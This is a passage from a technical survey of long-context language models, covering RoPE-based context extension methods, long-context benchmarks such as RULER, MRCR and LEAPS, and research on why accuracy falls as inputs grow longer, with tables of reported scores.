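After a fourfold extension to 32K, the model could still find most items but could hardly follow a chain. Lack of training on long texts may not be the only reason, because a sparse-attention model also trained only on 8K texts scored 67 percent on the chain task at 32K. Competition from irrelevant tokens probably contributes, and YaRN's single sharpening factor reduces it only roughly.

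The best rotation speed also differs between attention heads. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama 3 8B and found one head that spread its attention over hundreds of tokens, and over more as the text grew, while another always concentrated on one or two. Slowing the rotations helps a head that attends to distant tokens, but it can make a head that tracks the previous token drift to earlier ones. AdaRoPE therefore learns separate rotation speeds for each group of heads that share keys, and a separate attention sharpness for each head.

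To extend Llama 3 8B from 8K to 64K tokens, they started from YaRN's settings and trained only these RoPE values, at most about 50,000 numbers, on 100 book samples. They then tried training that also changed the model's behaviour through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. This stage used 600 million tokens of books. The table shows the average RULER scores:

| Method | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
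|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN, no training | 75.8 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 12.8 |
| AdaRoPE, only RoPE values trained | 82.1 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 51.9 |
| YaRN, then LoRA | 83.3 | 80.2 | 73.8 | 61.6 |
| AdaRoPE, then LoRA and RoPE values together | 84.0 | 82.9 | 76.0 | 69.1 |

YaRN alone failed almost completely at 64K. The second row shows that the original weights could do much better at that length, so unsuitable RoPE settings caused a large part of the failure. But training more than the RoPE values added another 17 points, and YaRN with LoRA did better than the best RoPE values with the original weights.

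Results for untrained YaRN vary between studies. On Llama 3 8B, Tang and colleagues measured scores of 37.8 at 32K tokens and 31.9 at 64K, while Wang and colleagues measured 66.8 and 12.8. Different scale factors may explain part of the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues set YaRN for 64K tokens and Tang and colleagues tested lengths up to 128K. In both studies, at least one other method scored far higher than YaRN at 64K.

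Training on long texts doesn't guarantee that a later extension will work. In *Shuffle the Context*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) raised the RoPE base of the chat version of Llama 3 8B to 8 million, then trained it on 4 billion tokens of books in 64K sequences. The conventionally trained model scored 85.2 on RULER at 32K and 57.3 at 64K. When they extended it further with YaRN, it scored 42.0 at 128K and 23.9 at 256K.

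Their own method gives the model practice with changed distances. It processes each training text twice. The first time, the positions are normal and the model learns to predict the next token as usual. The second time, all positions after a random point are increased by a random amount of up to 64K, so that the first part of the text appears farther away. The model learns to make the same predictions as in the first pass. The scores were higher at every length:

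| Training | 32K | 64K | 128K with YaRN | 256K with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 85.2 | 57.3 | 42.0 | 23.9 |
| PoSE | 87.2 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 43.2 |
| Two passes | 87.9 | 69.3 | 59.4 | 44.7 |

PoSE, an older method, trains the model on texts with such gaps in their positions, without comparing two passes. It achieved most of the improvement, which suggests that training on larger distances matters more than the comparison. The second pass makes each training step take about 1.6 times as long, but the two-pass method still outperformed conventional training when both had the same computing time.

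The gain varies by task. At 64K, the two-pass method raised the score on a multi-key task from 31.0 to 82.6 percent but lowered the score on variable tracking from 70.4 to 43.9. The method made less difference for Qwen3 4B, which Li and colleagues trained on sequences of 256K. At one million tokens with YaRN, it raised that model's score from 45.3 to 50.4.

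## How much accuracy do models lose on long inputs that fit in memory?

A model can give poor answers on a 128,000-token input even when the input fits in memory and within the model's declared limit. Current models do almost as well at this length as at 8,000 tokens on some tasks, but no better than guessing on others.

### From one needle to harder tests

The first popular long-context test was needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. It hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text about other things and asks a question that the sentence answers. The test no longer separates models well. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of Brazilian models, reports that most current models score above 98 percent, so the family's developers switched to harder tests.

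*Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu et al., 2023) found that models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long context than from its beginning or end, according to the summary in Arjmandi's *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026). Later tests don't always show this effect. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested needles at 11 positions and found no notable difference between them. But in another of its tests, models had to copy a long row of one repeated word with a single different word in it, and they were best at putting the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning.

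RULER (2024) added harder recall tasks, and NoLiMa (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the needle, which make the needle easy to find. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma points out that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's questions need such outside knowledge, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model missed the needle. But a model's knowledge is the same at every input length, so missing knowledge alone can't explain why Qwen3 4B did so much worse at 32K tokens than at 4K.

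### Current recall scores

A common recall test is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The input is a long conversation in which a user asks for many short texts, and several of the requests are identical. The model might have to write a given random prefix and then reproduce, word for word, the third of eight essays on the same topic. As *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* explains, the score is the similarity between the answer and the correct text, or zero if the prefix is missing.

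The best hosted models now do very well on the version with eight identical requests, or needles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model in September 2026, gives these scores:

| Model | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |

The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 83.5 on MRCR at one million tokens in its highest reasoning mode, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. That would put it between the two OpenAI models if DeepSeek used the same number of needles. The model is far too large to run on an ordinary home computer.

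Smaller open models do worse, even at much shorter lengths. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, ran many of them on three older types of test. The recall score is an average of four tasks from RULER and a similar benchmark, HELMET. MRCR has four needles here. In GraphWalks, the model gets a list of connections in a network and has to find, for example, all points within a few steps of a starting point. The table shows the scores at 8K and 128K tokens, in percent:

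| Model | Recall | MRCR | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 → 99.1 | 91.1 → 62.8 | 75.1 → 42.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.7 → 94.5 | 73.3 → 29.9 | 42.9 → 33.2 |
| Kimi Linear | 99.2 → 98.4 | 94.3 → 81.5 | 68.5 → 55.1 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (later version) | 99.8 → 98.5 | 30.4 → 26.7 | 33.4 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 98.2 → 93.8 | – | 78.3 → 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 → 52.6 | 75.1 → 19.9 | 75.8 → 24.1 |
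| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 → 72.5 | 38.3 → 24.6 | 2.5 → 4.7 |

Gemma 4 12B, which fits on a 12 GB card, loses only 5 points on recall but more than half of its MRCR score. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear does best on MRCR, even though its mix of linear-attention and full-attention layers makes its cache grow slowly. A slow-growing cache therefore doesn't rule out good recall.

Some of the lowest scores in this test have other causes. Qwen3.5 35B got zero on MRCR even at 8K tokens, probably because it left out the prefix, so the table omits that result. Reasoning models such as gpt-oss-120b also had up to 16,384 extra tokens for reasoning, and Yen and colleagues warn that adding these to a 128K prompt can exceed a model's native window. At 64K tokens, where both fit, gpt-oss-120b scored 83.5 on recall but still only 31.7 on MRCR.

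A large declared limit does not guarantee a good score either. *OctoLong* (2026) lists MRCR results for several older small models with declared limits of about a million tokens. Between 64K and 128K tokens, Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.2, a Llama 3.1 8B variant 3.4 and GLM-4 9B zero. A newer small model, Qwen3.5 4B, also scores poorly at greater lengths. *LongForge* (2026) reports results from training it further on eight collections of long-context examples. After training on the best collection, it scored 32.0 at 256K tokens with two needles and 14.8 with eight.

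Ordinary questions about documents seem to be easier than MRCR but harder than finding one needle. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32K and 128K tokens. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 95.5 to 90.5 percent, while Llama 3.1 70B lost 27.7 points. Most models also made up answers more often at 128K, with Llama 3.3 70B's rate rising from 41.7 to 53.9 percent. One model, Llama 3.2 1B, improved by 3.8 points.

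### Tasks whose answer isn't in the text

In all these recall tests, the answer or the facts needed for it are in the input. The main part of LEAPS, published in October 2026 by researchers at Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street, tests two other abilities. In state tracking, the model has to work out a final state from a long series of changes. In pattern learning, it has to infer a tendency from many examples and apply it to a new case.

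LEAPS has six datasets for each. For most of them, Yen and colleagues also calculated what a naive guess would score:

| Dataset | What the model has to work out | Naive guess |
|---|---|---|
| **State tracking** | | |
| Cups | Where three balls are after many swaps | Random cups |
| Coins | The size of three piles after coins are added, removed and swapped | The starting numbers |
| Order book | How many shares a new order would trade, and at what average price | The order's own quantity and price |
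| ML development | The next useful command in one of several parallel projects | None |
| Code tracking | A few lines of a file after a series of edits | The original lines, which are always wrong |
| Commit reordering | Which two consecutive code changes are in the wrong order | A random pair |
| **Pattern learning** | | |
| Rock-paper-scissors | The probabilities of two players' next moves | One third for each move |
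| Review ranking | How a simulated conference chair would rank new papers | The order in which they are listed |
| Kaggle | A market movement, from anonymous numerical data | No movement |
| Social media | A market movement, from posts | No movement |
| Chess | A top player's next move in a position new to that player | A random legal move |
| Forecasting | The probability of a real event, from news articles | An earlier market estimate, or 50 percent |

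The evaluation covered 30 models at lengths from 8K to 512K tokens, but only the hosted models were tested beyond 128K. Open models answered 300 questions per dataset, and hosted models answered 50.

At 128K tokens, the strongest open models scored above 90 percent on recall, but on LEAPS they often scored close to or below the naive guesses. Some scores fell by as much as 80 percent between 8K and 128K. The averages below are in standard deviations because the datasets use different scales. Zero is the mean over all models and lengths from 8K to 128K.

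| | State tracking, 8K | State tracking, 128K | Pattern learning, 8K | Pattern learning, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive guess | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.31 | −0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 12B | −0.12 | −0.62 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Kimi Linear | −0.15 | −0.36 | 0.41 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.97 | −0.93 | −0.44 | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.20 | −0.51 | −0.29 | −1.16 |

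At 128K, none of the open models in this table does noticeably better than the naive guess on state tracking. Results for pattern learning vary more. Both Gemma models stay above the guess at 128K, and the 12B model does better there than at 8K. A longer input contains more examples to learn from, but most models fail to benefit from them.

The hosted models did much better up to 128K tokens. At 512K, they had nearly perfect recall, but on Cups, Coins and Order book they were often no better than the naive guess.

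These scores may be lower than models would get in practice, partly because the researchers told them not to rely on code for state tracking. They wanted to test what a model can do by itself. A coding assistant could solve Cups with a short program if the program could read the list of swaps, but code helps less when the changes are described in ordinary prose.

Models can also fail because they run out of tokens while reasoning. In one failed Cups answer, a Qwen3.5 model wrote out the swaps one by one and reached its token limit at number 817. About 99 percent of the swaps in the task are irrelevant, because there are 100 tables of cups and the question concerns only one. When Yen and colleagues raised the limit from 16K to 32K tokens, scores hardly improved. Base models, which have had no chat or reasoning training, often matched or beat the versions that had. For Qwen3.5 35B, the base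 version scored −0.20 on state tracking at 128K, compared with −0.93 for the reasoning version.

The kind of change affects accuracy, as well as the number of changes. In the standard version of Coins, 10 percent of the changes are swaps between piles and the rest add or remove a coin. Raising the share of swaps to 90 percent cut some scores on short inputs by up to half. By 128K tokens, scores on both versions had converged at about 60 percent, below the naive guess.

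LEAPS shows that models fail more often on longer inputs, but longer Cups or Coins problems also have more steps, so a person with pen and paper would make more mistakes on them too. To test whether length itself lowers accuracy, an experiment has to keep the task the same and change only the amount of text around it.

### Adding text without changing the task

Chroma tested this on 18 models in July 2025. The company sells retrieval software, which selects relevant passages to shorten a model's input, so it benefits if long contexts work badly. It has published the code for repeating its tests.

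The researchers kept each needle and question the same and varied only the length of the surrounding text. Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. The better models could answer even the difficult questions when the input was short, so the questions weren't too hard for them.

They also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. When the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered performance and four lowered it further, and these drops grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

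All 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. This is hard to explain, because one might expect a needle to stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about past chats. The models answered each question once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the short version. But a person had already picked out the relevant parts for the short version, so the difference reflects both the length of the full history and the difficulty of finding those parts in it. For the Qwen models, the longer inputs also required YaRN, which can lower accuracy. Chroma shows most of its results only in charts, so the size of the losses is hard to compare with other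 studies.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove the need to search for the relevant facts. They used short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, plus a simple task in which the model is given the values of 50 variables and must add up three. They put the facts at the beginning, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question exactly.

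In 30,000-token inputs that included essays, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without error, as many as it did without the essays. Yet its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2 percent.

The essays might still have been distracting, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy again fell in every task, by 7 to 48 percent at 30,000 tokens. Even when they put the blank spaces first and the facts right next to the question, accuracy fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and up to 17 percent for Mistral 7B.

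Finally, they masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the two. These are the scores without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens, in percent:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
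| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

This is strong evidence that distance alone can reduce accuracy in these two models. It's less certain that this happens with ordinary text, because training doesn't normally include masked gaps of 30,000 tokens. In programming, Llama lost 50 points with masking but only 19.4 with blank spaces, although masking should be less distracting. The unfamiliar gap may have caused part of the loss.

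Hosted models from the same period mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces in the input, GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics, 1 in general knowledge and none in adding variables. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points in mathematics. The exception was a Claude model that lost 67.6 points in general knowledge, far more than in any other task.

Shortening the input restored much of the lost accuracy. Du and colleagues first had the model copy out the relevant facts, then gave it only those facts and the question in a new prompt. On inputs with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral 7B's mathematics score from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. The method works only if the model finds the right facts in the first step. For GPT-4o on two RULER question sets, the gain was at most 4 points.

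### Removing text without removing the answer

In August 2026, Arjmandi took the opposite approach and shortened long inputs to three Claude models and GPT-5.5. The study compared two ways of keeping only a quarter of the text. One cut out the middle, and the other removed only text that the model didn't need for the answer.

One of the benchmarks, BABILong, scatters short statements about people and objects through the text of old books and asks, for example, where an object is. The average scores on 240 questions, in percent, were:

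| Model | Full text | A quarter, middle removed | A quarter, all needed facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 5.8 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 15.8 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 | 28.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 30.8 | 95.0 |

Cutting the middle out of the texts removed at least one needed fact in more than 99 percent of cases, so length has little to do with the low scores in the third column. Arjmandi argues that any study that shortens texts this way mostly measures how often the answer is still in the text after the cut.

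When all the facts remained, the two weaker models improved by 8 and 10 points, and the two stronger ones hardly changed. On GraphWalks, removing irrelevant connections made no statistically significant difference to any of the four models' scores. On MRCR, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower without the irrelevant parts of the conversation.

This is only weak evidence that irrelevant text does little harm to strong models, because the median BABILong input had only about 7,000 tokens and some had no irrelevant text to remove. On questions that require two facts, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 90 percent correctly with no filler and 40 percent with 32K tokens of text, which suggests a larger effect. When that text was cut to a quarter of its length, the model scored 35 percent, so even 8K tokens may be enough to cause the loss. Each of these percentages is rough because it comes from only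 20 questions.

### A test in which length made little difference

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) provides some evidence against a general effect of length. Its inputs describe scientific papers and which of them cite each other, mixed with unrelated text. The model has to find out whether a chain of citations connects two papers, which of several papers is connected to a given one, or how many are. The researchers lengthened the input by adding unrelated text, without making the chains longer.

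| Model | 200,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 922,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38–44% | 38–44% | 38–44% |

Neither model's change in accuracy was statistically significant. For GPT-5.6 Luna, this may be because its accuracy was already close to the roughly 25 percent that guessing would get. The model never answered a counting question correctly at 200,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions, it answered no in 84 of 100 cases.

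Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell by 11 points, but the test was too small to tell whether this was chance. With at most 100 examples at each length, the true change could be anything from a small gain to a loss of more than 20 points. The result rules out the kind of collapse that LEAPS found in some open models, but it doesn't show that length is harmless.

The number of steps had a much clearer effect. At a fixed length of 200,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna and three open Qwen3.5 models scored 63 to 66 percent on chains of 4 papers and 39 to 48 percent on chains of 8. Tran and Saparov didn't test the Qwen models at other lengths.

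### Equal lengths, unequal difficulty

*More Documents, Same Length* (2025) kept the total length of the text constant but divided it among more documents. This lowered performance by up to 20 percent in most models, though Qwen2.5 was hardly affected.

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models a list of random words that took up about 128K tokens. The basic task was to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. Small changes to it made an enormous difference:

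| Task at about 128K tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five words that contain given strings | 87% | 95% | 76% |
| Find five words in alphabetical order | 97% | 62% | 8% |
| Find the longest alphabetical run | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Find five words, with eight near-misses scattered in the list | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Find five words, with the near-misses next to the answer | 98% | 70% | 2% |

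Claude's failures in the first row were all refusals to answer. A near-miss is an otherwise alphabetical run of words with two words swapped. The last two rows have the same kind and number of near-misses, yet Claude scores 1 percent in one and 98 percent in the other. Jain and Velingker suspect that grouping the near-misses creates a conspicuous region that the model can find and check.

Accuracy depends on the number of words as well as the number of tokens. When Jain and Velingker used shorter words, so that 128K tokens held 60,000 words instead of 26,000, GPT-5.4's score on the alphabetical task fell from 92 to 10 percent. In this comparison, the model could write up to 128K tokens. With the 16K limit used in the table, it scored 62 percent on the longer words, so the output limit also affects the score.

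### Do models use only half their window?

A common rule of thumb is that a model works well up to about half its declared context length. The RULER result for Qwen3 14B fits this rule, but Llama 3.1 8B worked well only up to a quarter of its declared length.

A model's effective length depends heavily on the accuracy the user needs. On eight-needle MRCR, GPT-5.6 Sol has an effective length of about 512K tokens, half of its million-token window, if the user needs 90 percent accuracy. If 70 percent is enough, the user can use nearly the whole window. GPT-6 Astra stays above 90 percent in both length ranges, so a user who followed the rule would give up half of its window unnecessarily, at least on this task.

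For an open model, the rule is even less useful. The table shows the longest input at which Gemma 4 31B reached three levels of accuracy in Yen and colleagues' tests, which went up to 128K tokens:

| Task | At least 90% | At least 75% | At least 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 128K or more | 128K or more | 128K or more |
| MRCR with four needles | 8K | 8K | 128K or more |
| GraphWalks | Not reached | 32K | 64K |

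The same model on the same computer can have an effective length of 8K or at least 128K depending on the task, so no fixed fraction of the window is right for both. For state tracking, the useful length may be no more than 8K, since Gemma 4 31B clearly beat the naive guess at 8K but barely beat it at 16K.

A fixed accuracy threshold also combines how good a model is at the task with how much accuracy it loses as the text grows. *100-LongBench* (2025) criticizes existing benchmarks for not separating the two. An alternative is to compare each score with the same model's score on a short input. On MRCR, the later Qwen3 30B-A3B keeps 88 percent of its 8K score at 128K, while Gemma 4 31B keeps only 69 percent. But Gemma scores 62.8 percent at 128K and Qwen scores 26.7, so a user who needs correct answers would still be better off with Gemma.

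## Why does accuracy fall within the trained length?

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on sequences of up to 128K tokens, so a prompt of that length contains no unfamiliar RoPE angles. Yet the model's recall score falls from 99.5 to 72.5 percent between 8K and 128K tokens. Researchers have proposed four main explanations: attention spreads over more tokens, long distances are rare in training texts, RoPE can't keep both meaning and position reliable over long distances, and models favour the start and end of the input. More than one can apply to the same model.

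### Attention spreads over more tokens

The softmax gives all the keys together a total weight of one, so every additional key takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant key has a score of 10 and the N − 1 other keys all have a score of 0. The relevant key's weight is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + N − 1)

| Tokens (N) | Weight of the relevant key | Score it would need to keep 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 84% | 10 |
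| 32,768 | 40% | 12.1 |
| 131,072 | 14% | 13.5 |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 15.5 |

At a million tokens, 98 percent of the result would come from irrelevant values. But the last column shows that a fairly small increase in the score would prevent this, because the score only has to grow with the logarithm of the length.

Real models differ from this example in several ways. Qwen3 14B has 1,600 query heads across its layers, and a few heads that find the right token may be enough. Training can also make attention much sharper. With a score of 20 instead of 10, the relevant key would still get 99.8 percent of the weight at a million tokens. Irrelevant keys also vary in score. Most may score so low that even thousands of them hardly matter, but a single close match can take much of the weight. At 4,096 tokens, one rival key with a score of 10 would cut the relevant key's weight from 84 to 46 percent,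 the same effect as adding about 22,000 keys with a score of 0.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives a general formula for attention that depends only on distance. The target's weight in a text of L tokens is 1/(1 + (L − 1)·r), where r is the average of e^(other score − target score) over the other tokens. In the example above, r is e⁻¹⁰. If r stays the same as the text grows, 1/weight increases linearly with L. For targets one, two and three positions back, a linear fit explained 91 to 94 percent of the variation.

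*LongGuard* (2026) found the same kind of dilution in six guardrail models, which check text for unsafe content. As the text around an unsafe passage grew, it drew attention away from the passage. When the researchers repeated the passage to remove the dilution, it received more attention at 32K tokens than at about 250, so length itself did not cause the loss of attention.

The content of the added text seems to matter more than its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. The filler was either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or statements of the same form, with nouns picked at random from a list of 51.

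With neutral filler, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 96 to 100 percent of the questions correctly at every length from 8K to 32K tokens. When the filler consisted of statements in the same form as the right one, it answered only 11 to 21 percent correctly. Liu also measured how much attention eight selected heads gave to the right statement. Depending on the model, it was 51 to 77 percent in a short text and 17 to 31 percent among competing statements. Across 126,473 trials, this attention explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much the models' predictions worsened, while length explained 2 to 8 percent.

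However, many of these questions had no single right answer. Because there were only 51 nouns, the filler also gave other codes for the river, about 50 on average at 32K tokens, and nothing in the text marked one code as correct. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens where no other statement was about the same noun, the models answered 97 to 100 percent correctly, although the filler had the same form as the answer. In these texts, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variation in the small remaining losses. The experiment is good evidence that neutral text does little harm in simple retrieval, but weaker evidence about how models choose between similar passages when only one is right.

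Liu also repeated the masking experiment in which Du, Tian and colleagues had found in 2025 that distance alone lowers accuracy. In the secret-code task, masking 32K tokens of neutral filler cost Qwen2.5 1.5B 46 percentage points, while the same filler cost nothing when the model could see it. The unfamiliar gap itself therefore does harm. On general-knowledge questions with 4,096 tokens of filler, the same model's scores were:

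| Filler | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank spaces | 36.0% |

Blank spaces reduced accuracy far more than neutral text did, although the model could attend to both. Tests that use masked tokens or blank spaces as filler may therefore overstate the effect of length on ordinary text.

If dilution causes a failure, sharper attention should help. Hu and colleagues' small models recovered much of their lost recall this way, but only at lengths beyond those in their training. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames dilution for retrieval failures at around a million tokens and examines several remedies. One of them multiplies every score by s · ln N, where s is a constant. If the relevant key's original score is Δ and the others have a score of 0, its weight becomes

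N^(sΔ) / (N^(sΔ) + N − 1)

When sΔ = 1, the relevant key keeps about half the attention weight at any length, and its weight rises as the text grows if sΔ is larger. Another remedy is sparse attention that selects whole documents.

### Long distances are rare in training

A sequence of L tokens has L − i pairs that are i positions apart. For example, a sequence of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair that is 2,047 positions apart. About a quarter of all pairs are separated by at least half the sequence's length, and only a sixteenth by at least three quarters of it.

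Real training texts contain even fewer widely separated token pairs because many documents are short. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, counted token pairs by distance in SlimPajama, a widely used collection of training texts. With sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, fewer than 20 percent of pairs were at least 1,024 positions apart, and fewer than 5 percent were at least 1,536 apart.

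Training in stages increases the imbalance, because a model such as Qwen3 is trained on the longer distances only in a short final stage. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), rare distances contribute almost nothing to the average error that training reduces, so training hardly adjusts the weights for them.

An and colleagues tested the idea by training two 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other on 4,096. Every 10 billion tokens, they measured the longest text in which each model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer sequences reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But both models could handle 1,280 tokens once they had seen about 100 billion pairs of tokens that far apart. The number of pairs at a given distance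 therefore predicted the models' progress better than the maximum sequence length did.

The remedy they proposed, called STRING, replaces rare distances with common ones when the model runs. For a context of 131,072 tokens, it works roughly as follows:

1. Leave distances below 43,690 tokens, a third of the context, unchanged.
2. Subtract 43,690 from every longer distance.
3. Add 128 to the reduced distances, so that distant tokens don't appear closer than the nearest neighbours.

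A token 100,000 positions back, for example, gets the rotation for a distance of 56,438. No distance in the calculation then exceeds about two thirds of the trained length. The weights stay the same. These are the scores at 128K tokens, in percent:

| Model and test | Normal positions | STRING |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, finding four numbers | 66.0 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RULER | 77.0 | 80.0 |
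| Llama 3.1 70B, RULER | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2 72B, RULER | 53.7 | 84.6 |

The models could evidently use distant text better than they normally do. Shortening the distances isn't enough, though. When YaRN was set to fit the whole text into the same two thirds of the range, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.3 on RULER, slightly below its original score. STRING's gain was also uneven. On RULER's aggregation tasks, such as listing the most frequent words, the 8B model improved only from 36.2 to 37.6 percent.

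These models date from 2024, and developers have since put more effort into long-context training. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on sequences of 512K tokens in a late stage of training. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the model's average error in predicting the next token kept falling as the context grew, up to the longest text tested. Training on long sequences therefore seems to help, though the average error can fall even if the model often misses a particular fact.

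Adding more of the longest examples doesn't always help. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) compared two training mixes for models that read both images and text. One followed the natural lengths of the documents, and the other contained more examples close to the 128K maximum. The natural mix scored 1.3 points higher on finding one piece of information, 0.1 higher on finding several and 1.7 higher on reasoning. The researchers concluded that a model needs practice at many distances.

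Scarcity also can't explain why models with identical training data differ. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) describes models trained on the same 140 billion tokens and then on the same 10 billion tokens of 64K-token texts, in the same order. They differed in design choices such as grouped-query attention, and these choices affected their long-context results. Scores before the long-context stage largely did not predict scores after it, even on shorter versions of the same tests.

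### RoPE has to encode both meaning and position

An attention score should be high when a key's content matches the query, wherever the key is. It should also change when the key moves, because otherwise the model can't tell positions apart. RoPE uses the same rotations for both purposes. Wu and colleagues describe two ways in which this can go wrong:

- **Semantic reversal:** a change of distance alone reverses the order of two keys. For example, the query for "country" prefers "France" to "chair" at distance zero but prefers "chair" at some other distance.
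- **Positional insensitivity:** moving a key by one token changes its score too little for the model to tell the two positions apart.

A simplified head with only two pairs shows why it's hard to avoid both. Suppose "France" leads "chair" by

cos(0.0001·m) + r·cos(m)

at a distance of m tokens. The first term comes from a slow pair that takes about 63,000 tokens to complete a turn, and the second from the fastest pair, with strength r. The order reverses when the sum becomes negative, which can happen once the slow term has fallen below r.

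| Strength of the fast pair (r) | Largest change from moving one token | Reversals begin at about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 14,700 tokens |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 10,500 tokens |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 4,500 tokens |

A stronger fast pair makes neighbouring positions easier to distinguish but causes reversals at shorter distances. If the head needs a change of at least 0.48 between neighbours, the order stays reliable only up to about 10,500 tokens. Slowing the slow pair to a tenth of its speed would raise this limit to about 105,000. A larger RoPE base has roughly this effect, but it also slows the medium-speed pairs, which help with position.

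*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derived a minimum base for a given context length, because the preference for similar tokens over random ones weakens with distance. A model with too small a base can still predict text well but lose the ability to retrieve distant information. In *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (2026), Du, Harris and colleagues proved that as the context grows, the probability that a preference between two keys reverses approaches 50 percent, as does the probability that a far position scores higher than a near one. Their experiments suggest that many heads and layers aren't enough to overcome this.

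Wu and colleagues proved a more precise result in September 2026. Over a long range of distances, the fast pairs' combined contribution behaves much like random noise with an average near zero. To keep neighbouring positions distinguishable, the fast pairs must make up at least a certain share of the score. The required share rises with the context length, and a larger share makes reversals more likely. Under the theorem's conditions, there is therefore a length M_max beyond which a head fails at least one of two requirements:

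- The order of the two keys reverses at no more than a chosen fraction of distances.
- Moving by one token changes the difference between their scores by at least a chosen amount, somewhere in the context.

The theorem applies to a single comparison between two keys in a single attention head. It assumes that the query and keys stay fixed while only the distance changes, and that the noise is close enough to a normal distribution at each length considered. M_max also depends on how many reversals and how small a change one is willing to accept, so there is no general limit for Qwen3 or Llama. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the head is reliable below M_max. It also doesn't cover how heads and layers work together, and a head that fails one requirement may still be useful for a task that needs only the other.

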